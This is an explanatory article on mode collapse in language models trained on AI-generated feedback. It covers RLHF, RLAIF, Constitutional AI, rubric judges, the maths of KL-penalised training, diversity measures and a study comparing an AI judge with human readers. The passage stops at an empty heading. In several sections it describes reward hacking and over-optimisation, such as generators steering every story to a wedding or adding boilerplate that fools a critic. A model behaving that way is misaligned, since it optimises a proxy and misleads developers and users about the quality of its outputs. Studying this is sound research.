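# Mode collapse under AI-generated feedback, and the safeguards of diversity regularisation and human spot-checks

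## AI feedback and mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a generative model's outputs concentrate on a few kinds of answer, although many kinds would be acceptable. For example, a language model asked a hundred times for a short story may return a hundred versions of the same one. Developers increasingly train language models on scores, rankings or written comments from other AI systems, called critics, and this may make mode collapse worse. If critics' verdicts vary less than people's do, the feedback is homogeneous, and the model in training (the generator) can settle on whatever narrow range of outputs scores best, including outputs that users dislike. Researchers have proposed two main safeguards. Diversity regularisation adds a term or rule to training that rewards variety among outputs or prevents its loss. In a human spot-check, people review a small sample of outputs, or of the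 critic's verdicts, to catch the critic's errors.

### Training on human preferences

AI feedback mostly enters training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure researchers first built around human raters. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) still ranks RLHF as the dominant way to align language models with what people want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using it to turn OpenAI's text predictor GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT, and most later versions of RLHF follow the same steps.

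A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The resulting model then wrote between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the data pile up quickly. From these comparisons a second network, the reward model, learned to give any answer a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two answers predicts which one a rater would choose:

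$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers and $r$ is the reward. A reward gap of zero means even odds, while gaps of 1 and 3 mean that raters choose the higher-reward answer about 73% and 95% of the time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this model assumes that all raters share one underlying scale of quality. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A split verdict may come from carelessness or from two groups with different tastes, but the reward model represents both as the same small gap.

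In the last step the generator (the "policy", in the language of reinforcement learning) answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left unchecked, this can drive the generator into gibberish that happens to exploit a flaw in the reward model. Developers therefore hold it close to a reference model, usually the one that imitated the human examples, by subtracting a charge called the KL penalty. The quantity to maximise is the average, over prompts and the generator's own answers, of

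$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $\pi$ is the generator's probability of giving the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. Beta sets the price of departure: making an answer twice as probable as it was under the reference model costs about $0.69\beta$ in reward. The reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and on one answer. The hundredth copy of a poem earns exactly what the first one did, and only the KL term registers how widely the generator spreads its probability.

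Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator directly on the comparisons. DPO increases the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, measured against the same ratio in the reference model.

### Replacing the human rater

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this loop but uses an AI model as a rater. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, is the early landmark. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, so they wrote 16 principles, the "constitution". A model answered prompts that invite harmful replies, criticised each answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it, and the researchers trained a model on the rewrites. That model then produced two answers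 to each prompt. A separate feedback model received the pair as a multiple-choice question, along with a principle such as choosing the less harmful answer, and its probabilities for options A and B became the label. The team mixed 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture, and continued as in RLHF.

Even this first trial produced extreme verdicts and stock answers. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on them gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by clamping the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which in effect restored some of the doubt that a divided group of people would have shown. Assistants that trained too long also began to add boilerplate, such as "you are valid, valued, and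 cared for", to most of their replies to hostile prompts. Rewording the principles and using all 16 seemed to help, though the researchers judged this by reading samples and did not measure diversity.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, extended the method to summaries and helpful dialogue, where human evaluators liked the results about as well as those of RLHF. They showed the labelling model every pair of answers in both orders, since models tend to favour an answer for its position, and averaged the two verdicts. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also tried direct-RLAIF, which replaces the reward model with a language model that scores each answer from 1 to 10 during training. A language model instructed to score or rank outputs is usually called a judge.

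Much current work gives the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object, the constitution being general and the rubric specific. The reward is a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

in which $s$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The template in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus pitfalls. Rubrics let developers apply reinforcement learning to tasks that have no checkable answer, and they can be cheap: in a worked example in *Autorubric* (2026), with 402 prompts and about seven yes-or-no criteria for each, the judge cost roughly $12 for 50 training steps.

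A long rubric usually puts many questions to one rater rather than drawing on a panel of raters. In the set-up formalised in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), the same language model evaluates every criterion. Often a model writes the criteria too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to condense rubrics of 20 to 30 items into two to five broader dimensions, on which a judge then gave yes-or-no verdicts. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge trained on the scores and explanations of a stronger model. The judge also does not normally see whether the generator is repeating itself. Under the template in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), it reads the user's question, one response and one criterion. The template warns against criteria that a response could satisfy by keyword stuffing or length, but a judge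 that sees only one response cannot penalise sameness across responses.

### The term "mode collapse"

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. One produces images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The first network can succeed by producing only a few convincing kinds of image. Trained on handwritten digits, it might output nothing but ones. In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution, which here means a common kind of image, and the collapse is the loss of most of the peaks. RLAIF is similar in that one neural network learns to satisfy another. However, a GAN's critic keeps learning and may come to treat the over-produced digit as a sign that an image is fake, whereas a fixed RLAIF judge will reward the same kind of output indefinitely.

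*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post by the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022), popularised the term for language models. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. Asked whether bugs are real, the newer model almost always replied that there is no one answer to the question, and it gave many of the individual words a probability above 99%. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci's answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42. Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities used to pick each word, did not restore the variety. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 soon produced incoherent text. When janus altered a sentence in the middle of an answer, the text that followed usually accommodated the change and then returned to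 nearly the same ending.

In the post's original title, janus attributed the mode collapse to RLHF. After publication, janus learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, so janus changed the title and put a correction at the top. OpenAI had said only that its deployed models used the same human feedback data and a "similar but slightly different training method". The observations still describe that model, but they are not evidence about what RLHF does.

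One case in the post does involve reinforcement learning against an automated critic. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled a model that the company had accidentally trained too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever opening it was given. At least once, it broke off the story, inserted a section break and began a new story about a wedding. This remains the standard illustration, although the anecdote is second-hand and the prompts came only from a fiction dataset.

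### Mode collapse, over-optimisation and model collapse

The wedding parties combine two faults, over-optimisation and mode collapse, that can also occur separately. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher score from the critic still means higher approval from people. Liu and colleagues call it reward hacking and attribute it to the difference between a learned reward and the true usefulness it stands in for. The reward model learns from one range of answers, but training moves the generator into another, where the scores may be wrong. Because the algorithm searches for high scores, it tends to find the answers the reward model overrates. Mode collapse is a loss of variety in the outputs, whether or not people like them.

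Model collapse is a different process from mode collapse. It can occur, even without a critic, when developers train successive models on text that earlier models wrote. Rare material drops out first, and the text then drifts away from the human original. A generator that has undergone mode collapse could speed up model collapse by making the recycled text less varied, but mode collapse can happen within a single training run.

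Suppose a generator answers a hundred requests for a short poem about the sea. If all hundred poems are rhymed quatrains about a sailor coming home, and most readers enjoy the one they get, the generator has collapsed but is not over-optimised. A reader who sees only one poem cannot notice the repetition, but a teacher whose thirty pupils all used the same assistant will notice at once. If all hundred poems are wedding scenes that readers dislike, because the critic scores weddings highly, the generator is both collapsed and over-optimised. If the poems vary in form, subject and mood, but the critic rewards obscure metaphor and each poem has so much of it that readers give up halfway, the generator is over-optimised without mode collapse. Rating poems one at a time would not detect the repetition in the first case, and a diversity score would not detect the excess metaphor in the third.

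Uniform output is not a problem for some requests. A generator asked for the product of 17 and 24 should answer 408 every time. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the rater with an automatic checker. But such tasks were a minority of early customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in the InstructGPT data, compared with about 18% for classification and question answering.

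### Measuring diversity

The simplest measure of diversity divides the number of different two- or three-word sequences in a batch of outputs by the total number of sequences, so a repetitive batch scores low. This takes little compute, but it measures only wording, so a hundred poems that tell the same story about a sailor can still score well if each words it differently. The ratio also tends to fall as texts get longer, which makes it a poor way to compare models whose outputs differ in length.

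Sentence embeddings come closer to measuring meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average similarity over all pairs of outputs then measures how alike the outputs are. How well this works depends on which features of the text the model captures. Two poems may get a high similarity score because both mention the sea, even if they differ greatly in tone.

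Entropy measures unpredictability. If the kinds of answer have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is zero when one kind always appears and highest when all kinds are equally likely. Researchers often calculate it over the next word, because the model supplies those probabilities directly. That version can mislead, since a story may take an unpredictable route, word by word, to the same wedding.

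The effective number of ideas, $e^H$, converts entropy into a count. Suppose 90 of the hundred sea poems are about the sailor's return and the other ten each have a subject of their own. Eleven subjects appear, but the entropy is about 0.56 and the effective number is only 1.7. Eleven equally common subjects would give 11. The result depends on how finely a person or model groups the poems by subject.

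Each of these measures can be applied to repeated answers to one prompt or to answers to many different prompts, and the two results can differ. Under most wordings of the random-number request, text-davinci-002 had a clear favourite, but a quite different wording often changed it, for instance from 97 to 33 or 42. Its answers were narrow within a prompt and less so across prompts. The wedding model steered unrelated prompts to the same subject, and the boilerplate in Constitutional AI likewise appeared in answers to questions that had little in common. Diversity scores taken across prompts also rise merely because the prompts have different subjects. A model can therefore look varied on a broad test set while giving each user the same answer at every retry, and a test that samples each prompt only once cannot detect this.

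## What theory predicts when a critic is uniform

The KL-penalised objective of RLHF and RLAIF has an exact solution. Given the reward of every answer, it shows how often a perfectly trained generator would give each one. The calculation is the same whether the generator is trained on the votes of a divided public or on the verdicts of a critic that hardly varies. Real training runs move towards this optimum but stop short of it.

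### The optimum of KL-penalised training

For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$, summing to one, that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Imagine shifting a sliver of probability towards answer $y$. Per unit of probability, the shift brings in $r(y)$ of reward and adds $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta$ to the penalty. At the optimum no shift between answers can help, so reward minus added penalty must come to the same constant for every answer. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

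$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes in its proof of the formula, so there is no second optimum for training to find. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

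$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with the reward gap between them. At a beta of 0.1, every 0.23 of extra reward multiplies an answer's odds by ten. Only the ratio of reward to beta matters, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving beta, and a value of beta means little without the scale of the rewards.

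### A divided vote

Reward models learn their gaps from comparisons. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the choice model behind RLHF fits the votes exactly when the gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting that gap into the ratio above gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training therefore raises the odds of the vote to the power $1/\beta$. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* for RLHF and DPO, which share an optimum. They give the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. The table shows the resulting odds in favour of the preferred answer when the reference model is equally likely to give either answer.

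| Raters' split | Odds at beta 0.1 | Odds at beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 55/45 | 7.4 to 1 | 520 million to 1 |
| 80/20 | 1 million to 1 | $10^{60}$ to 1 |
| 98/2 | $8 \times 10^{16}$ to 1 | $10^{169}$ to 1 |

At a beta of 0.1, a 55/45 split becomes about 88% for the favourite, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999%, and a 98/2 split becomes effectively 100%.

Suppose that 55% of readers prefer a rhymed poem about the sea and 45% prefer an unrhymed one, and that a critic picks the rhymed poem 98 times out of 100. The critic agrees with the majority, so it would pass a test that checked only whether it picks the more popular poem. But a generator trained on the readers' votes would still write the unrhymed poem about 12 times in 100, while one trained on the critic's verdicts would never write it in any number of attempts a person could make, because the critic favours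 the rhymed poem much more consistently than readers do.

If the readers had split 80/20, a more confident critic would have made little practical difference, because the readers' own votes would already have reduced the minority poem's probability to one in a million. At a beta of 0.01, even the 55/45 vote practically eliminates it. A uniform critic therefore causes a loss of diversity that human feedback would not when people are almost evenly divided and the KL penalty is strong enough to preserve that division under human feedback. With a weaker penalty, both kinds of feedback lead to collapse, and the choice between them mainly affects which answer wins.

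An answer can dominate the output even if most people don't like it best. Slocum and colleagues extend the result to many answers, assuming that a single reward scale can represent the public's choices. The probability of an answer is then proportional to its reference probability times $p_{\text{best}}^{1/\beta}$, where $p_{\text{best}}$ is the share of people who like that answer best. Suppose a sea poem can have any of nine subjects, all equally likely under the reference model. A fifth of readers like the returning sailor best, and a tenth prefer each of the other eight. At a beta of 0.1, the sailor's two-to-one advantage over each other subject becomes 1,024 to one, and the sailor appears in 99% of the poems. The effective number of subjects falls from 8.7 in the readers' tastes to 1.06 in the generator's output.

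Slocum and colleagues apply the same reasoning to wording. They argue that when a reader has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal generator will still use one of them nearly all the time. This is slightly overstated, since an exact tie would leave the reference model's odds unchanged. But a 51/49 preference is enough to give one synonym 98% of the uses at a beta of 0.01.

### A critic that always returns the same label

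As the vote approaches unanimity, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ grows without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider the extreme case of two answers, one of which every rater prefers. A larger reward gap always predicts these labels slightly better, so no finite gap fits them perfectly. The optimal policy therefore gives the rejected answer zero probability, however large the KL penalty. More generally, the penalty constrains the policy less as the labels approach unanimity.

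Labels can also look unanimous only because there are few votes. If 80% of people prefer an answer and a developer asks three people, all three will choose it about half the time. With one vote per pair, every label looks unanimous. Collecting more human votes would reveal the disagreement, but calling an AI judge more times may not, because a judge run without randomness returns the same label every time.

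Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also explain why ordinary RLHF holds up better than this suggests. Reward models trained on all-or-nothing labels underfit them, which helps here because it keeps the reward gaps finite. DPO skips the reward model and loses that protection. The amount of protection depends on how much the reward model underfits. One that predicts a label with 99.9% confidence has a reward gap of 6.9, which at a beta of 0.1 still means odds of about $10^{30}$ to 1. The researchers' remedy replaces the unbounded gap with a bounded preference probability, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) builds on it.

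On this account, the clamp in Constitutional AI seems less ad hoc. It kept probabilities between 40% and 60%, so no single comparison could produce a reward gap above 0.41. With a beta of 0.1, this limits the odds of one response over the other to 58 to 1.

The infinite gap arises from pairwise labels. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 10, or adds up the criteria of a rubric, supplies a bounded reward without any fitting, but the exponential still applies to that reward.

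### Collapse as the target of training

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the strongest claim that this formula supports: under common settings, a generator would collapse even if training worked perfectly, with unlimited computing power and good data. They show that each step of KL-penalised training moves the generator towards the distribution $\pi^*$, so its diversity after perfect training depends on whether $\pi^*$ is varied. They define a varied distribution as one that gives every high-reward answer a high probability, and under those settings $\pi^*$ does not. The objective itself can therefore cause the loss of diversity that researchers often blame on poor exploration or imperfect optimisation.

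Their main example uses two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and differ by 0.1 in reward. On a rubric scored from 0 to 1, that gap could come from one criterion with a tenth of the weight. At a beta of 0.001, which they describe as common, the better answer becomes more than $2.6 \times 10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. At a beta of 0.1, the odds would be only 2.7 to 1. Penalising only low entropy, instead of divergence from a reference model, gives the same exponential relationship between reward and odds.

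When the reference model favours the worse of two good answers, beta determines which one the trained generator prefers. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the rewards are 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model is nearly seven times as likely to give the lower-reward answer. By the formula, the trained generator should give both answers equally often at a beta of about 0.13. When they trained generators on either side of that value, the preference flipped as predicted, with the worse answer more likely at 0.15 and the better one more likely at 0.10. At a beta of 0.05, the better answer is 22 times as likely as the worse one. Lowering beta therefore switches the generator's preference, and both answers stay common only in a narrow range around the balance point.

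Those results concern where training ends. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the route. They take a generator that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and adjusts its preferences continuously to raise its average reward. They prove that for any two outcomes $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

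where $p_i$ is the current probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. The probabilities on the right-hand side come from the sampling: the generator learns more often from what it already does more often. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gets the larger push, which makes it more common still. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal.

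Their equation supports that conclusion only if a worse outcome is also present, because when every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. Suppose a generator starts with two equally good answers at 36% and 24%, which earn a reward of 1, and a bad one at 40%, which earns 0. By the time the bad answer has fallen to 1%, the good ones are at about 80% and 19%, so the odds between them have grown from 1.5:1 to roughly 4:1. The drift continues after that, but slows as the bad answer disappears.

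Sinha and colleagues also state that the equation holds with or without a KL penalty. But their proof contains no KL term, and with one the claim conflicts with the formula for the optimum, under which equally rewarded answers finish at their reference odds. KL-penalised training that runs to completion should therefore bring the two good answers back to 1.5 to 1. The drift may still dominate if training stops early or uses a very small beta.

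A small experiment in the same paper shows this drift. An agent moves through a grid towards one of two goals with equal rewards. The first can be reached by 35 paths and the second by 7. If all 42 paths were equally likely, the agent would reach the first goal 83% of the time. When trained with GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each attempt against others in the same batch, and with an entropy bonus, the agent found both goals early on but later went to the first nearly every time. An idea that a language model can word in many ways might gain a similar advantage over one that it can word in only a few, though the grid is much simpler than a language model.

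### Familiar text

None of this mathematics depends on whether the votes come from people or from a model. Human raters also bring a bias of their own that narrows a generator. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour typical text, because they find it easier to process and tend to like what they have met before. They write the reward as true usefulness plus a bonus for familiarity:

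$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

Here the reference model's own log-probability stands in for familiarity, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is a noise term that does not depend on the answer. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

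Among equally useful answers, the second factor is constant, so the probabilities are proportional to the reference distribution raised to a power greater than one. Suppose a base model tells four equally good coffee jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2 and the shares become 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. Higher powers push the top joke's share towards 100%. A slight preference for the familiar among raters is enough to cause this, even if they don't agree that the top joke is funnier.

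To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, so any difference in their helpfulness ratings had another source. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an error of 0.07.

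The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is less certain. At a beta of 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 would mean a power of 6.7, and the top joke's share would rise from 40% to 87%. However, the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from log-probability per token (a word or part of one), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the bias applies to the average per token, the power for a 20-token joke is about 1.3, and the top joke's share rises only to 44%. Lowering beta to 0.01 would then raise it to about 71%. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality, since typical text may be clearer. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that generated text is worse at both ends of the probability range, so some preference for predictable text may be sound judgement.

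AI critics seem to have the same bias. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that language models used as evaluators overrated probable text and underrated improbable text on two tasks, correcting grammar and turning data into prose. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models on single words. When prompted for the best thing, all ten gave higher scores to more frequent words, and seven did so even when prompted for the worst. The researchers suspect that reward models inherit tendencies from their underlying language models. If so, a critic built from the same base model as the generator would reward nearly the same quantity that appears in Zhang and colleagues' formula.

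This could create a loop in which each generation of models writes more predictably and then, when developers reuse it as a judge, rewards even more predictable writing from the next. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* offers evidence against the second step, since it found that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed which writing they preferred as judges.

### Noise and bias

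Why should a critic's mistakes do more harm than people's, if people make more of them? The usual argument is statistical. Suppose each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two raters have correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ raters then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With 40 independent raters, the error variance falls to a fortieth. With a correlation of 0.5 between raters, it falls only to about half, and no number of extra raters will take it below half. Repeated calls to one judge are close to the case of $\rho = 1$, where averaging achieves nothing. A reward model does much of this averaging by itself, because it is fitted to patterns that hold across thousands of comparisons. It therefore tends to average out one rater's occasional lapses but learn a critic's consistent preferences, such as a preference for weddings.

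If a critic adds a bonus $b$ to every story with a wedding, the optimal generator's odds of including a wedding are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{b/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model puts a wedding in 1% of its stories and the bonus is 0.5, which means the critic chooses the wedding story 62% of the time when two stories are otherwise equal. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal generator puts a wedding in 60% of its stories. A bonus of 1 raises this to 99.6%.

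The first premise, that human errors are independent, is only partly true. People share typicality bias, so adding raters will not remove it. They also share stylistic preferences, which a reward model can amplify. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced biases in preference models to features that differ between the chosen and rejected answers in their training data, and concluded that standard RLHF magnifies these subtle biases. People and critics therefore differ in degree, depending on how large $\rho$ is for each.

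Independent errors also pull every vote towards 50/50. If 90% of people prefer one answer and a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, the recorded split is 74/26. The errors average out in the sense that the favourite still wins, but the fitted gap is less than half what it would have been without them, and the odds at a beta of 0.1 drop from 3.5 billion to 1 to about 35,000 to 1. Human carelessness therefore limits collapse by accident. A critic that makes fewer random mistakes supplies better labels but weakens this protection.

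Whether sharpening the raters' votes is a loss depends on the task. Slocum and colleagues point out that where variation in the votes is error, sharpening works like a majority vote and improves the result. In their training data, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and the paper cites a view that much of this disagreement was noise. But sharpening also erases real differences in taste, which the reward model cannot distinguish from errors.

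There is better evidence for the other premise, that critics share errors. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* lists earlier findings that judges favour one answer position regardless of content, longer answers, their own writing, and the writing of models related to them by training data or lineage. Training can push a generator towards the length, familiarity and house style that judges favour, because these are features of the text, but the generator cannot control the position in which its answer appears.

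Using critics from different developers would help only if their biases differed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models give higher scores to text to which a particular language model assigns unusually high probability, and linked the correlations it found to the Llama, Qwen and Gemma model families. Text from all three is common in the public datasets on which developers train reward models, so critics from different developers may have learned the same bias from the same data.

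### Equal scores and tiny probabilities

A critic can be uniform without adding any narrowing. If it gives two answers the same reward, the ratio formula leaves them at their reference odds, whatever the value of beta. For example, a checker that accepts every valid proof of a theorem returns the same verdict on every call, but it rewards all valid proofs equally. Uniform feedback narrows the optimum only when the critic consistently gives different rewards to answers that people would have rated equally.

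The format of the feedback therefore matters. A judge that must choose between two equally good poems will give unanimous labels if it has even a slight but consistent preference. A rubric of yes-or-no criteria gives many poems the same total and leaves them tied. But when beta is as small as 0.001, a score difference of 0.01, which could come from rounding or a stray word, becomes odds of 22,000 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues also stress that equal rewards never make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one, so a generator that started with 90% sailor poems will keep writing 90% sailor poems even when all poems are tied.

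The KL penalty is a second safeguard against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the formula for the optimum to show that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the trained generator does too, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse. The mathematics is correct as long as rewards are finite, so it does not cover the unanimous case that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe.

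But the guarantee of a nonzero probability is too weak to be useful. After an 80/20 vote at a beta of 0.1, the minority answer keeps a probability of about one in a million, so a user who asked a hundred times would have roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance of seeing it. With a 98/2 critic, the probability falls to about one in 80 quadrillion. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of words, including gibberish, so a nonzero probability is not enough to count an answer as part of the model's range.

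## Comparisons of AI critics with human raters

Studies in which AI critics and people judge the same material can test the theory's premise that critics' verdicts vary less than people's. Few such studies exist, and most were designed to answer other questions. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that an AI judge preferred the short stories of one type of model in 98.3% of pairs, while that type won 55.2% of readers' votes. These figures are close to those in the invented example, where the critic picks the rhymed poem 98 times out of 100 and readers split 55 to 45.

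### Sixty pairs of short stories

The researchers tested whether reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, write better fiction. For each of 20 premises, they paired stories from reasoning models with stories from models without that training. They compared GPT-5, at two settings for the length of its reasoning, with GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which made 60 pairs. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read every pair without knowing which model had written which story. With no option to declare a tie, they chose the better story overall and on five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity.

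GPT-5 won 60.0% and 62.9% of the overall votes under its two settings, and DeepSeek-R1 won 42.9%. With so few readers, none of these results differs reliably from an even split. Individual readers varied much more, with one choosing the reasoning model in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. The judge chose the reasoning model in all 40 GPT pairs and in 19 of the 20 DeepSeek pairs.

To measure how far the readers agreed, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha,

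$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled the same votes at random across the items. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that. Across the six questions, the readers' alpha averaged 0.070. Two readers gave the same answer 53.9% of the time, when chance alone would give about 50%. For overall preference, alpha was only 0.038.

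Alpha depends heavily on the question, so a low value does not by itself show that raters were careless. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) had people assess comments that language models had written about short stories. Alpha was 0.95 on whether a comment praised the story or suggested changes, but 0.15 on whether a story that the model had called perfect really was perfect. Alpha can also be modest when nearly everyone agrees. On whether the output counted as feedback at all, the raters' answers were 95% similar, yet alpha was 0.49, because almost every item got the same answer and chance agreement was therefore high.

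The judge in the short-story study scored stories one at a time instead of comparing them directly. It combined five configurations of language models: three of Llama 3.1 70B, one of Llama 3.3 70B and one of Qwen3.5 397B. Each configuration scored one of the five qualities from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the story with the higher average as the judge's choice. This procedure can exaggerate unanimity. A story that averages 3.6 beats one that averages 3.4 every time, although a person with the same mild preference might pick either. DeepSeek-R1 won 95% of its pairs with an average lead of only 0.214 points. Over all 60 pairs the reasoning models led by 0.411 points. Averaging the five scores also removes ties and cancels out the occasional quality on which the other story did better. On single qualities, with ties split evenly, the reasoning models won 89.2% of the comparisons.

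The two headline percentages also measure different things, since the judge gave one overall verdict per pair and the readers cast seven votes. If each vote had gone to the reasoning model independently with a probability of 55.2%, a majority of the seven would have favoured it in about 61% of pairs. Neither correction removes the gap. On single qualities, the judge's figure was 89.2%, compared with 58.0% of the readers' votes, and all five configurations leaned the same way when each scored everything.

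In training, whether the judge's verdicts are recorded as choices or scores could matter more than the judge's opinion. If a reward model learned only a preference for the reasoning models' kind of story from the judge's choices, 59 wins out of 60 would give a reward gap of 4.08. At a beta of 0.1, and starting from even odds, the optimal generator would then favour that kind of story by about $5 \times 10^{17}$ to 1. The readers' votes would give odds of 8 to 1. Using the judge's scores directly as the reward, with their average lead of 0.411, would give 61 to 1. Most of the shift in this example therefore comes from turning mild but consistent score differences into choices.

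The reasons for the judge's preferences are only partly clear. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, and across all 120 stories shorter sentences went with higher scores, especially for engagement. Readers also leaned towards shorter sentences. But the judge chose DeepSeek's R1 over the other DeepSeek model in 19 of 20 pairs, even though the two wrote sentences of similar length. The preference for probable text found in other critics doesn't explain the judge's choices either, because the reasoning models' stories were less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B, the model used in three of the five configurations.

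The researchers had also checked the judge against people beforehand, choosing the configurations whose scores best matched average human ratings on an older set of 97 stories. The combined judge reached a rank correlation of 0.644 on that set. Those stories came from people and from models of very uneven ability, so the differences in quality were larger. A judge can pass that kind of test and still give nearly unanimous verdicts on stories that readers disagree about.

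### Twenty-five raters per answer

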